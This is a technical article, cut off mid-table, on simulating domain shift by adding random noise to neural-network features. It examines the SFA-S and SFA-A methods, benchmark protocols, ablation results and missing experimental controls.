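# Adding noise to learned features to simulate domain shift without domain labels

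## Domain shift, domain labels and learned features

Domain generalisation is the area of machine learning concerned with training models to work on kinds of data that were absent from their training set. A classifier that is accurate on one hospital's scans is often less accurate on another's, and similar drops occur between cameras, cities and drawing styles. One simple remedy is to add random noise to the numbers that a neural network computes internally from each image. Researchers hope that this noise resembles the differences between the training images and those the network will process later, so that nobody has to collect examples of those differences or record where the training images came from.

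PACS contains pictures of seven things (dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people) in four styles. In *A Simple Feature Augmentation for Domain Generalization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary network on the photos, art paintings and cartoons, and it classified 70.3% of the sketches correctly. Accuracy was 94.4% when they instead held out the photos and trained on the other three styles. To improve accuracy on unseen styles, they rescaled and shifted the output of the penultimate layer by random Gaussian amounts during training, but still required the network to predict the correct class. They turned the noise off for testing. The features of a sketched horse lie some distance from those of painted and photographed horses. If the noise spreads each training horse's features over a region around their original position, the boundary between horses and dogs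 has to move farther from the horses, and the sketch may then fall on the correct side.

### Definitions

A *domain* is a source or setting of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one drawing style. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced the widely used test suite DomainBed, represents domain $d$ as a probability distribution $P^d(X,Y)$ over inputs and class labels. *Domain shift* is a difference in distribution between the training data and the data met later. A *domain label* records which domain a training example came from. With domain labels, a training example is a triple $(x, y, d)$, such as a picture, the class label "horse" and the domain label "cartoon". Without them, it is the pair $(x, y)$, which still includes the class label.

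*Domain generalisation* means training a model on one or more source domains so that it works on a target domain not seen in training. It is harder than domain adaptation, where unlabelled target examples are available during training.

It helps to split the network in two. A feature extractor $F$ turns an image $x$ into features $z = F(x)$, and a classifier $G$ turns the features into a prediction $G(z)$. Near the end of the network $z$ is a plain vector; in the middle it is a grid, with many channels and a value for each channel at each position in the image. The baseline throughout is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which is ordinary training on the pooled source data:

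$$\min_{F,G}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(G(F(x_i)),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Feature augmentation replaces $G(z)$ by $G(A(z))$ during training, where $A$ is some perturbation. When $A$ is random noise, the label $y$ stays as it was, which is legitimate only if the noise is *label-preserving*, meaning that the original class is still the correct one afterwards. Too much noise turns a horse into something else and teaches the network a falsehood.

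The formula above does not contain $d$, but training can still use domain labels. Li and colleagues write their objective as an average within each domain followed by an average across domains, and DomainBed gives every algorithm one small batch from each training domain. Both practices give small and large domains equal weight, and both require knowing which images come from the same domain. So in a DomainBed comparison, "without domain labels" describes the noise and the loss but not the whole pipeline.

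### What a domain label records, and what its absence hides

Outside benchmarks, domain labels are often missing. Matsuura and Harada (2019), in *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains*, give the example of an image search for "dog", which returns a mix of close-ups of faces, dogs in landscapes and drawings of dogs. Sorting these images into domains by hand takes time and money, and it is not obvious what the domains should be.

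Even where domain labels exist, they may describe the wrong thing. The four domains of VLCS, another benchmark, are the four photo collections its images came from. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) points out that the real differences lie in background and viewpoint, and a collection's name gives no information about either. Matsuura and Harada grouped the PACS training images by style statistics (the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel) and used the groups as domain labels for a method that needs them. Average accuracy was 74.38%, against 74.08% with the human labels. The 0.3-point gap is too small to show that clustering is better, but it suggests that the human labels were unnecessary on PACS. The clusters largely matched the official styles. In medical images, *Prompt-driven Latent Domain Generalization for Medical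 Image Classification* (2024) found a much weaker match between clusters and recorded domains.

Domain information can still help. In a control experiment on the OfficeHome benchmark, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025, *What's in a Latent?*) gave the classifier a summary vector of each image's true domain and gained 3% over the strongest baseline.

A short calculation shows what a method loses without $d$. For any class $y$, the covariance of the features splits into two parts:

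$$\operatorname{Cov}(z\mid y)=\mathbb{E}_{d\mid y}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(z\mid y,d)\big]+\operatorname{Cov}_{d\mid y}\big(\mathbb{E}[z\mid y,d]\big).$$

For horses, the first term on the right measures the variation among photographed horses and among painted horses. The second measures how far the average photographed horse lies from the average painted one, which is the domain shift within the source data. Pairs $(x,y)$ are enough to estimate the left-hand side, but separating the two terms requires either domain labels or guessing the domains by clustering, in which case the number of domains is also a guess. Even with domain labels, the source data do not determine the shift to the target.

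In the same formula, the between-domain term is present when the training set pools several source domains, even without domain labels. A method that copies the overall variation of a class will therefore pick up some of the variation between domains. Li and colleagues rely on this for the adaptive version of their noise. With a single source, the term is zero, and the same method can only copy the variation of horses within one style. Noise with a preset shape does not depend on the number of sources. By contrast, the feature-mixing method in *Cross-Domain Feature Augmentation for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2024) requires both domain labels and at least two source domains, because it swaps parts of features between domains.

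### Why perturb features instead of images

The older way to prepare a network for varied inputs is to alter the training images by cropping, flipping or recolouring them. This works well when someone knows which alterations to make. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Dataset Augmentation in Feature Space*, object that this knowledge does not transfer to other kinds of data. They cite work on detecting singing voices in which, of a range of audio alterations, only pitch shifting and random frequency filtering seemed to help, and neither has any use outside audio. Richer changes, such as putting a new background behind the same car, require a generative model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Deep Networks with Semantic Data Augmentation*, note that this adds computation, because the generator must be trained first and then run throughout the network's training.

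Domain shift is easier to simulate in features because deep networks tend to turn complex variation in images into movement along straight lines in feature space. Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues (2016) gave evidence for this in *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*. They took a network already trained to recognise objects and computed its average features for a set of faces with some attribute, such as glasses, and for a set without it. The difference between the averages is a vector $w$. They added a multiple of $w$ to the features of a new face and searched for an image whose features matched the sum. The resulting image showed the same person wearing glasses. Human judges preferred these edits to those of a purpose-built generative model by about twelve to one.

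This is good evidence that some directions in feature space have a meaning, but it is limited. The method worked best on aligned images, and the two sets had to resemble the target face; if the people with beards were also older, the vector aged the face as well. Most importantly, Upchurch and colleagues found their directions from labelled examples, so their result doesn't show that a direction drawn at random is meaningful. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car, for which a random step might correspond to "getting older" or "flying". They instead draw steps that follow the variation already present within each class.

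*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, a 2022 survey, cites experiments suggesting that altering the data itself is better than altering learned features when suitable data alterations exist. In practice, the two are usually combined. Li and colleagues, for example, kept the standard image alterations on PACS and VLCS and also added noise to the features.

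### Forerunners

DeVries and Taylor were early to try adding noise to learned features. They scaled Gaussian noise to each feature's spread across the dataset, and warned that a perturbed vector might no longer resemble its class. On recordings of spoken Arabic digits, the noise cut the error from 1.36% to 1.10%, a modest gain given that results varied by about 0.15 points between runs. Pushing each example away from a neighbour of the same class (extrapolation) cut the error to 0.74%, while averaging neighbours (interpolation) increased it. The training and test data came from the same dataset, so the experiment provides little evidence about domain shift.

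*Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) blends examples of different classes. It picks a layer at random, runs two batches of images up to that layer, and replaces their features $z$ and $z'$ with $\lambda z+(1-\lambda)z'$, where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. It blends the class labels in the same proportion, then runs the remaining layers and computes the loss. Because the labels change with the features, the method does not require the blended features to keep their original label.

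Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2020) made simulating unseen domains the stated purpose of the noise in *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification via Learned Feature-Wise Transformation*, which deals with recognising new classes from a handful of examples. Their layer multiplies each feature channel $c$ by a Gaussian random number $\gamma_c$ with mean 1 and adds another, $\beta_c$, with mean 0, using the same two numbers at every position in the image. The noise sizes can be set by hand or learned by training on one source domain and checking the result on another. Learning them requires several source domains and domain labels.

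### The benchmarks

Eight datasets recur in the experiments on feature noise. The counts below come from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz for the five DomainBed datasets and from Liu and colleagues for Camelyon17 and FMoW. Li and colleagues describe Digits-DG.

| Dataset | Content | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits-DG | Digits differing in font, stroke colour and background | 4 digit datasets (MNIST, MNIST-M, SVHN, SYN) | – | 10 |
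| PACS | Animals, objects and people | Photo, art, cartoon, sketch | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | Photos of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people | 4 photo collections | 10,729 | 5 |
| OfficeHome | Everyday objects | Art, clipart, product, real | 15,588 | 65 |
| TerraIncognita | Wild animals caught by camera traps | 4 locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Objects in many styles | Clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch | 586,575 | 345 |
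| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides, tumour or normal | 5 hospitals | 455,954 | 2 |
| FMoW | Satellite images of land use over 16 years | 5 regions | 141,696 | 62 |

What changes between domains varies widely across datasets. In PACS and DomainNet, the drawing style changes. In TerraIncognita, the animals stay the same but the vegetation behind them changes. In Camelyon17, the patients, the staining and the scanner all change together. Noise that imitates one of these shifts won't necessarily imitate another.

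### Leave-one-domain-out testing and model selection

The usual protocol is *leave-one-domain-out*. Each domain in turn is the target while a model trains on the rest, so PACS yields four models and four accuracies, and papers report the average. In the single-source variant, a model trains on one domain and is tested on all the others.

The awkward part is *model selection*: choosing the learning rate, the strength of the noise and the moment to stop. In ordinary machine learning one tries several settings and keeps whichever does best on held-back data from the test distribution. Here the test distribution is off limits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three rules:

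- Pool held-back images from all the training domains and pick the model that does best on them. This assumes that the target resembles the sources.
- Hold out each *training* domain in turn, pick the settings with the best average on the held-out ones, and retrain on everything. This assumes that the target differs from the sources roughly as they differ from one another, and it needs domain labels.
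- Pick the model that does best on data from the target. This "oracle" breaks the rules and serves only as a reference.

The choice of selection rule affects the scores considerably. Plain ERM on PACS scored 85.7% with pooled validation, 83.3% with held-out training domains and 87.1% with the oracle. On TerraIncognita, the oracle score was 5.5 points higher than the pooled score. By comparison, none of the eight specialised algorithms tested beat ERM by more than one point on average under any single rule. Researchers who tune their own method on the target domain, but tune the baseline without it, can therefore report a gain that comes entirely from the difference in selection rules.

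Without domain labels, a practitioner has to select models by pooled validation, which is biased against strong noise. Strong noise may lower accuracy on familiar styles while raising it on unfamiliar ones, but pooled validation measures accuracy only on the familiar styles. More generally, *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) found that checkpoints that scored well on validation data from the training domains often did poorly on the target domain.

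Target data can also influence model selection in less obvious ways. Thomas and Ghadiyaram, whose method guesses domains by clustering, report results for each target using the number of clusters that gave the best test accuracy on that target. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add that researchers can narrow the range of settings to suit the target before starting a search that itself uses no target data. They recommend testing each trained model on several target domains at once, which makes it harder to tune to any one of them. On three DomainNet targets, this reduced the advantage of oracle selection from 0.82 to 0.53 points.

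Their other complaint is that nearly all these experiments start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large labelled collection of mostly photographs. Yu and colleagues froze such a network and trained only its last layer on the PACS source domains. It scored 97.7% on held-out photos, against 97.4% when they trained the whole network, but only 45.9% on held-out sketches, against 77.1%. So what the network learns from paintings and cartoons contributes little to its high accuracy on "unseen" photos. On OfficeHome, the frozen network scored higher on average, 67.9% against 65.5%. A noise method that only kept a network close to its pretrained features could therefore score well there without simulating any domain.

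## Gaussian noise of fixed size

The simplest feature noise has a size fixed before training. Li and colleagues call their version SFA-S, the simple form of stochastic feature augmentation. Their adaptive form, SFA-A, adds further noise shaped by each class's variation. On Digits-DG, where ERM averages 73.7% on unseen digit styles, they report 79.2% for SFA-S, a gain of 5.5 points from a few lines of code. But their ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, give reason to doubt that the noise works by imitating domain shift.

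Noise in hidden layers can improve accuracy even when the training and test data come from the same domain. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs and hidden layers reduced the number of misclassified test digits from 154 to 85. Poole et al. suggest that noise surrounds each training example with a ball in feature space, and that the network can classify reliably only if the balls of different classes do not overlap. Training therefore pushes the classes apart, which is also how SFA-S is meant to work.

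### The algorithm

A training step of SFA-S runs as follows, once the feature extractor $F$ has computed features $z$ for a batch of images:

1. For every number $z_k$ in the features, draw a multiplier $\alpha_k$ from a Gaussian with mean 1 and an offset $\beta_k$ from a Gaussian with mean 0.
2. Compute the noisy features $\hat z=\alpha\odot z+\beta$, where $\odot$ means multiplying number by number.
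3. Run the rest of the network on $z$ and on $\hat z$, and compute the loss of both predictions against the original class label.
4. Add the two losses, with a weight $\gamma$ on the noisy one, and update the whole network.

In symbols, the noise and the training objective are

$$\alpha\sim\mathcal N(1,\sigma_1 I),\qquad \beta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_2 I),\qquad \min_{F,G}\;L_{\text{ERM}}+\gamma\,L_{\text{noisy}},$$

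where $I$ is the identity matrix, $L_{\text{ERM}}$ is the ordinary loss on clean features and $L_{\text{noisy}}$ is the same average with $G(\hat z)$ in place of $G(z)$.

The noise is off at test time, and the features need no rescaling because the multiplier averages 1 and the offset averages 0, which centres the noisy features on the clean ones. The clean loss trains the network on exactly the computation it performs at test time.

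For a given $z_k$, the noisy value is Gaussian with mean $z_k$ and variance $\sigma_1 z_k^2+\sigma_2$. The offset is *white noise*, meaning Gaussian noise that is independent across feature dimensions and has the same variance in each. The multiplier disturbs large features more than small ones and leaves features that are zero unchanged. Most layers end with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so many features are exactly zero and only the offset can change them.

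When the features form a grid, Li and colleagues draw a separate multiplier and offset for each channel at each position, whereas Tseng and colleagues use one pair per channel for the whole image. A new background colour or a thicker pen changes a channel in a similar way at many positions, and independent draws almost never produce this pattern. Later layers also combine neighbouring positions, which averages out some of the independent noise.

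### A worked pass

Suppose an image of the digit 3 has the features $z=(2,\,1,\,0.5)$, and the classifier separates 3s from 8s by the score $s=z_1-z_2-z_3$. It predicts 3 when the score is positive, and the loss for a true 3 is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$. This example leaves out normalisation, which is discussed below.

The clean score is $2-1-0.5=0.5$. The prediction is correct, and the loss is 0.474. Now draw $\alpha=(0.6,\,1.3,\,-0.4)$ and $\beta=(-0.3,\,0.5,\,0.9)$, none of them unusual when $\sigma_1=\sigma_2=1$. The noisy features are

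$$\hat z=(0.6\cdot 2-0.3,\;\;1.3\cdot 1+0.5,\;\;-0.4\cdot 0.5+0.9)=(0.9,\;1.8,\;0.7).$$

Their score is $0.9-1.8-0.7=-1.6$, so the classifier predicts "8". The label is still "3", so the loss is 1.784. With $\gamma=3$ the total is $0.474+3\times1.784=5.826$, and the noisy copy accounts for more than nine-tenths of it. Gradient descent then adjusts the classifier and the extractor to raise the score of this 3.

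Because the third multiplier is negative, it flips the sign of the gradient that reaches the extractor through the noisy copy of the third feature. On this draw, the noisy loss therefore pushes that feature in the wrong direction. With $\sigma_1=1$, about 16% of multipliers are negative. These errors partly cancel over many draws, but even the default setting perturbs the features strongly.

### Settings, and the meaning of sigma

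Li and colleagues set $\sigma_1=\sigma_2=1$ on all three of their benchmarks and changed the rest of the recipe to suit each.

| Benchmark | Network | Starting weights | $\gamma$ | Training steps | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits-DG | 4 convolutional layers | Random | 3 | 6,000 | 0.01 |
| PACS | ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 1 | 3,500 | 0.001 |
| VLCS | AlexNet | ImageNet | 1 | 4,000 | 0.0002 (classifier), 0.0001 (extractor) |

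On Digits-DG they used batches of 42 images, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) of 0.0005. The first 500 steps were a warm-up with the ERM loss only. They also L2-normalised the final features (divided the feature vector by its length) and report that this made training more stable.

As printed, $\sigma$ is a variance, because it stands where the covariance matrix belongs in the notation $\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)$. Li and colleagues put a full covariance matrix in the same place in SFA-A. Their code could still differ from the formula, since the usual software for drawing Gaussian numbers takes a standard deviation. The conference's page for the paper links to no code that would settle this. The two readings agree at the default of 1 and differ at other values. A range from 0.01 to 1000 spans a factor of 100,000 in $\sigma$, but if $\sigma$ is a variance,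 the standard deviation runs from 0.1 to about 32, a factor of roughly 316.

### Noise family, layer and components

All the ablations use Digits-DG. Each column in the table below gives the leave-one-domain-out accuracy (%) on one target. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Noise | MNIST | MNIST-M | SVHN | SYN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 95.8 | 58.8 | 61.7 | 78.6 | 73.7 |
| Offset only, uniform | 95.6 | 63.8 | 62.3 | 83.0 | 76.2 |
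| Offset only, Laplace | 95.5 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 82.1 | 76.8 |
| Offset only, Gaussian | 95.9 | 64.0 | 65.0 | 82.9 | 77.0 |
| Multiplier only, Gaussian | 96.1 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 84.1 | 78.3 |
| Both, layer 0 | 96.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 81.9 | 76.8 |
| Both, layer 1 | 96.3 | 66.0 | 66.9 | 82.9 | 78.0 |
| Both, layer 2, $\sigma=1$ (default) | 96.7 | 66.3 | 68.8 | 85.1 | 79.2 |
| Both, layer 3 | 95.8 | 65.5 | 66.8 | 87.3 | 78.9 |
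| Both, $\sigma=0.01$ | 96.2 | 65.4 | 67.9 | 85.0 | 78.6 |
| Both, $\sigma=0.1$ | 96.4 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Both, $\sigma=10$ | 96.4 | 65.5 | 67.4 | 83.8 | 78.3 |
| Both, $\sigma=100$ | 96.4 | 65.2 | 67.2 | 84.3 | 78.3 |
| Both, $\sigma=1000$ | 96.0 | 64.5 | 67.3 | 84.8 | 78.2 |

The family of the noise makes little difference. Gaussian offsets have the best average, but Laplace offsets, which produce more extreme values, do slightly better on MNIST-M and SVHN. Uniform offsets have a lower average almost entirely because of SVHN. Li and colleagues do not report whether they gave the three families equal variance. The usual unit settings would make the variances unequal, since a uniform draw between −1 and 1 has a variance of one third and a Laplace draw with scale 1 has a variance of 2. The results may therefore partly reflect differences in noise strength, and they give no good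 reason to think that real domain shifts are Gaussian.

Adding noise to a later layer works better than adding it to the first (layer 0), where the average is 76.8%. The default row and the layer-2 row are identical, so the default position is the third of the four convolutional layers. Noise at layer 0 may be less effective because it passes through three more layers of the averaging over positions described above. It may also be less effective because early layers compute edges and colours, and random changes to these need not add up to a coherent change in the digit. The ablation cannot separate these two explanations. The ranking also varies by target, and on SYN the last layer is best by more than two points.

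The default has the highest average accuracy on the target domains, both among the four layers and among the six strengths. Li and colleagues do not state how they chose the layer. If they chose it from these results, oracle selection inflates the 79.2%, but only slightly, because the last layer scores 78.9%.

Their conclusion that any of the noise families, in any of the layers, improves on ERM does not hold everywhere. *CNN Feature Map Augmentation for Single-Source Domain Generalization* (2023) describes a layer that crops, flips, rotates and blurs feature maps and adds Gaussian noise to them. In its ablation on OfficeHome, small Gaussian noise lowered accuracy on clipart, the hardest of the four domains. The comparison with SFA-S is indirect because the layer includes other operations, but clipart is the kind of distant target on which noise should help.

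### The strength result

If noise helps because it resembles domain shift, accuracy should rise and then fall as the noise gets larger. Noise much smaller than the shift would leave the network close to ERM, at around 73.7%. Once the noise is much larger than the distance between classes, it would no longer preserve labels, so accuracy should drop.

The measured curve is nearly flat. Average accuracy rises from 78.6% at $\sigma=0.01$ to 79.2% at 1, then falls to 78.2% at 1000. All the values are within one point of each other and at least 4.5 points above the ERM figure. Li and colleagues give no error bars, so it is unclear how much of the one-point range is chance. The ERM figures were originally published with 95% intervals of 0.3 to 0.6 points per target over five runs. If the errors on the four targets are independent, the average is uncertain by about a quarter of a point. Differences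 of 0.3 points between neighbouring strengths then mean little, but the full one-point range is probably more than chance.

At the weak end, $\sigma=0.01$ is a standard deviation of 0.1, so most multipliers lie between 0.9 and 1.1. This setting already delivers 4.9 of the 5.5 points. Part of the explanation may lie in the objective. When the noise is slight, the noisy loss almost equals the clean loss, and with $\gamma=3$ the total is about four times the ERM loss. With a learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, a plain gradient step on the weights $w$ becomes

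$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,(4\nabla L_{\text{ERM}}+\lambda w)=w-4\eta\Big(\nabla L_{\text{ERM}}+\frac{\lambda}{4}w\Big).$$

This is ordinary training with four times the learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay. The equivalence also holds with momentum. On Digits-DG, the effective learning rate is 0.04 instead of 0.01, and the 500 warm-up steps act as a learning-rate warm-up, after which the step size quadruples.

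A higher learning rate can improve robustness by itself. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images with a misleading shortcut, such as digits whose colour nearly always matched their class in training but not in the test set. Test accuracy rose with the learning rate across several datasets and architectures. On a ResNet-18, a high learning rate did as well as or better than the other training choices they tried, including weight penalties and changes to the loss, when judged on robustness and compressibility together. However, they did not test Digits-DG, a misleading colour is only one sort of shift, and they varied the learning rate by much more than a factor of four. Their result makes the learning rate a plausible explanation for the gain here, but does not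 show that it is the cause.

At the strong end, the puzzle is that the noise does so little harm. With $\sigma=1000$ the multipliers have a standard deviation of about 32, and 49% of them are negative. One safeguard is the clean loss, which continues to train the network on undisturbed features. The L2 normalisation is probably another. Write the noisy features as

$$\hat z=z+\sqrt{\sigma}\,(\varepsilon\odot z+\eta'),$$

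where $\varepsilon$ and $\eta'$ are standard Gaussian draws. When $\sigma$ is large, the second term dominates, and increasing $\sigma$ further mostly makes the whole vector longer. The last convolutional layer passes a longer input on as a longer output, apart from small constant terms, and normalisation of the final features then divides the length out. The classifier therefore receives much the same inputs at $\sigma=100$ as at $\sigma=1000$. This fits the measurements, which are 78.3%, 78.3% and 78.2% for the three strongest settings. In that case the upper half of the range is a test of one strength under three names.

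### The missing control

The plateau could still be an effect of noise if any amount of noise were enough. Testing this would require a run that has no noise but is otherwise identical. The ERM row in the table is not such a run, because Li and colleagues evidently copied it from earlier work. *Learning to Generate Novel Domains for Domain Generalization* (2020), which appeared a year before SFA-S, lists the same baseline accuracy on all four targets, to the decimal.

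Li and colleagues copied the ERM baseline from published work, which is common practice, and used the same network architecture, but they trained their own models differently. The researchers who published the baseline started with a learning rate of 0.05, divided it by ten every 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and stopped after 50, using batches of 128 images. Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 42, and they do not mention reducing the rate. The ERM row and the row for $\sigma=0.01$ therefore differ not only in the noise but also in the weighting of the loss, the warm-up, the normalisation, the batch size and the learning-rate schedule.

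This also complicates the learning-rate explanation. An effective rate of 0.04 is high compared with the 0.01 that Li and colleagues chose, but no higher than the baseline's initial 0.05. If step size matters here, the reason may be that their effective rate stayed high while the baseline's rate fell to 0.0005 for the last ten epochs. A fair test would tune the learning rate separately with and without noise. In their practical guide to training with dropout (noise that randomly sets features to zero), Srivastava and colleagues (2014) advise using 10 to 100 times the best learning rate for a standard network, because noisy gradients tend to cancel one another.

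Li and colleagues ran one relevant control, in which they removed the noise but kept the L2 normalisation, and found no improvement. This rules out normalisation alone as the source of the gain, but they report no number for the run and do not say whether it kept the second loss term. If it kept that term, the total loss was exactly four times the ERM loss, and the lack of improvement would be good evidence that even slight noise matters. Otherwise, the effect of the larger loss remains untested.

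Three further runs, which Li and colleagues don't report, would settle most of this: SFA-S with $\sigma=0$ and $\gamma=3$, ERM with four times the learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay, and ERM under the rest of the SFA-S recipe. Their ablation does show that the *size* of the noise accounts for about one point. The other 4.5 points come from something that all six noise strengths share, which may be the presence of noise or the training recipe.

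### How a network can escape the noise

There is a further reason why a fixed $\sigma$ need not correspond to a fixed amount of disturbance. The network learns its own features, and training can make them larger. Suppose the classifier computes $Wz+b$. Multiply all features by a constant $c$ and divide the classifier's weights by $c$. Predictions on clean features stay the same, but with an additive offset the output is

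$$\frac{W}{c}(cz+\beta)+b=Wz+b+\frac{1}{c}W\beta.$$

The noise has shrunk by a factor of $c$. With $c=100$, an offset that used to flip predictions hardly affects them, and the noisy loss falls without any improvement in how the classes are arranged. Weight decay opposes this, because larger features normally require larger weights in the extractor, but the opposition is weak when the decay is small. With a multiplier instead of an offset, the trick fails:

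$$\frac{W}{c}(\alpha\odot cz)+b=W(\alpha\odot z)+b.$$

The noise grows along with the features, so enlarging them gains nothing.

In *Walking Noise*, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) observed both behaviours. Because they were interested in analogue computer chips, whose calculations are slightly random, they left the noise on at test time as well as in training. They added noise to one layer at a time and recorded the noise strength at which a network lost half of its achievable accuracy above chance. Networks trained with additive noise withstood much more of it than networks trained without it. Those that also used batch normalisation, which rescales each feature to a standard size over a batch of examples, did so by learning larger weights. In LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, the average weights in the affected layers were 13 to 51 times as large as in a comparison run that kept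 every weight between −1 and 1.

Weights grew much more in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales features, than in networks without it, where the same ratio stayed between 0.6 and 1.7. The position of the noise explains this growth. When the noise enters between a layer's weights and the rescaling step, large weights make the noise small relative to the features. The rescaling then returns the features to a standard size, so later layers need not adapt. When the noise enters after the rescaling, the features already have a standard size and cannot grow relative to the noise. Borras and colleagues found that robustness levelled off at such positions. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), a thesis that applies the same procedure, emphasises the second effect and concludes that batch normalisation counteracts weight growth, so models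 with it are often less robust to additive noise. When Borras and colleagues added noise to every layer at once, batch normalisation made a plain multilayer network less robust on all five of their datasets, but made LeNet-5 more robust on all four image datasets.

The same reasoning applies to L2 normalisation. Dividing by the length before adding noise fixes the size of the features, so the network can't enlarge them to make the noise negligible. It still can if the division comes after the noise, since $(cz+\beta)/\lVert cz+\beta\rVert$ approaches $z/\lVert z\rVert$ as $c$ grows. In the default Digits-DG setup, the noise enters at the third layer and the normalisation applies to the final features, so it probably does nothing to prevent enlargement. The quartered weight decay would make enlargement even easier.

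Borras and colleagues were surprised to find that networks can also learn to withstand multiplicative noise. In networks with batch normalisation, some layers tolerated multiplicative noise with a standard deviation of $10^{10}$ while accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, fell by no more than ten percentage points. The features had become nearly binary. A feature of zero stays at zero whatever the multiplier, while any other feature becomes a huge number of random size and sign, so later layers can still distinguish zero from nonzero features. To check this, the researchers replaced the values in each cluster with a single number, and accuracy hardly changed. The method requires noise-free later layers to decode the pattern, and it worked only partly without batch normalisation.

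SFA-S applies multiplicative noise first and then additive noise. Borras and colleagues tested this order too, and found that networks could still binarise their features under strong noise of both kinds, even when the additive noise was up to ten times as strong as the multiplicative noise, but could not do so when the order was reversed. For SFA-S with a large $\sigma$, a noisy feature has a variance of about $\sigma(z_k^2+1)$. A feature of size 10 therefore fluctuates about ten times as widely as a feature of zero, and this ratio is the same at $\sigma=10$ and at $\sigma=1000$. A network that has learned to use the ratio would be unaffected by the noise strength, which is another possible reason for the flat upper half of the curve.

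The component ablation is consistent with this explanation. Offsets alone, which a network can escape by enlarging its features, gave 77.0%, multipliers alone gave 78.3%, and the two together gave 79.2%. But Li and colleagues do not report how large the features became, so their results don't show whether either escape occurred. Recording the average length of the features during training would be an easy way to find out. The same $\sigma=1$ could be a severe disturbance in one network and a negligible one in another, so a practitioner who copies the setting may not get noise of the same relative strength.

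## Noise shaped by each class's own variation

White noise is equally strong in every direction, including the directions that lead from one class to another. If the features of horses lie close to those of dogs, the noise will sometimes push a horse across the boundary, and the network will then train on dog-like features labeled "horse". Li and colleagues designed SFA-A to reduce this risk. For a horse, it adds another random offset that is larger in the directions in which the features of the training horses vary more. Adding this offset should usually produce the features of another plausible horse.

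The argument is sensible, but white noise with $\sigma=1000$ still scored within about a point of the best setting on Digits-DG, so the noise may do little damage for SFA-A to repair.

### The update and the draw

SFA-A keeps a *class-conditional covariance* $\Sigma_c$ for each class $c$. This matrix has the variance of each feature within the class on its diagonal, and its other entries record how pairs of features vary together. Training adds these steps to SFA-S:

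1. Collect the features of several batches. If they form a grid, average each channel over all positions, so that each image gives one vector $\bar z$.
2. For each class, blend the covariance of these vectors into the running estimate: $\Sigma_c\leftarrow\rho\,\Sigma_c+(1-\rho)\operatorname{Cov}(\bar z\mid y=c)$.
3. In each batch, draw one vector $\xi_c\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma_c)$ per class.
4. Add it to the features of every image of that class, along with the white noise: $\hat z=\alpha\odot z+\beta+\xi_y$.

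Li and colleagues set $\rho=0.3$ and updated the matrices every 8 batches on Digits-DG, every 12 on PACS and every 20 on VLCS. With this $\rho$, the latest group of batches supplies 70% of the estimate, the group before that 21%, and everything older 9%. They also trained the feature extractor at twice the learning rate used for SFA-S on all three benchmarks, which complicates any comparison between the two methods.

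All images of a class in a batch share one draw, so the whole class moves together. This seems closer to domain shift than separate draws, since a change of drawing style also moves many horses in a similar direction, but the expected loss is the same either way. The loss on an image depends only on the noise added to that image, and a shared draw has the same distribution as a separate one. (Batch normalisation after the noise would be an exception, because it makes each image's output depend on the rest of the batch.) Sharing does make the gradient fluctuate more, since a batch of 42 digits contains at most ten independent draws instead of 42.

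### How domain variation enters without domain labels

The covariance $\Sigma_c$ of a class, pooled over all source domains, is its average covariance within a domain plus the covariance of its domain means. Noise with covariance $\Sigma_c$ therefore includes variation along the direction from painted to photographed horses, even without labels showing which horses are paintings.

Suppose there are two features. Painted horses centre on $(-2,0)$ and photographed horses on $(2,0)$, in equal numbers, and within each style the covariance is $0.25I$. The overall mean is $(0,0)$, and the domain means contribute $\operatorname{diag}(4,0)$, so

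$$\Sigma_c=0.25I+\operatorname{diag}(4,0)=\operatorname{diag}(4.25,\,0.25).$$

The boundary between horses and dogs now runs horizontally, one unit above the horses. The table compares three kinds of noise added to a horse at the centre of its own style. The white noise has the same total variance as the class-shaped noise, $4.25+0.25=4.5$, but splits it equally between the axes.

| Noise | Horizontal variance | Vertical variance | Crosses into "dog" | Moves at least 4 units towards the other style |
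|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-shaped, two source domains | 4.25 | 0.25 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| White, same total variance | 2.25 | 2.25 | 25.2% | 0.4% |
| Class-shaped, one source domain | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.3% | Practically never |

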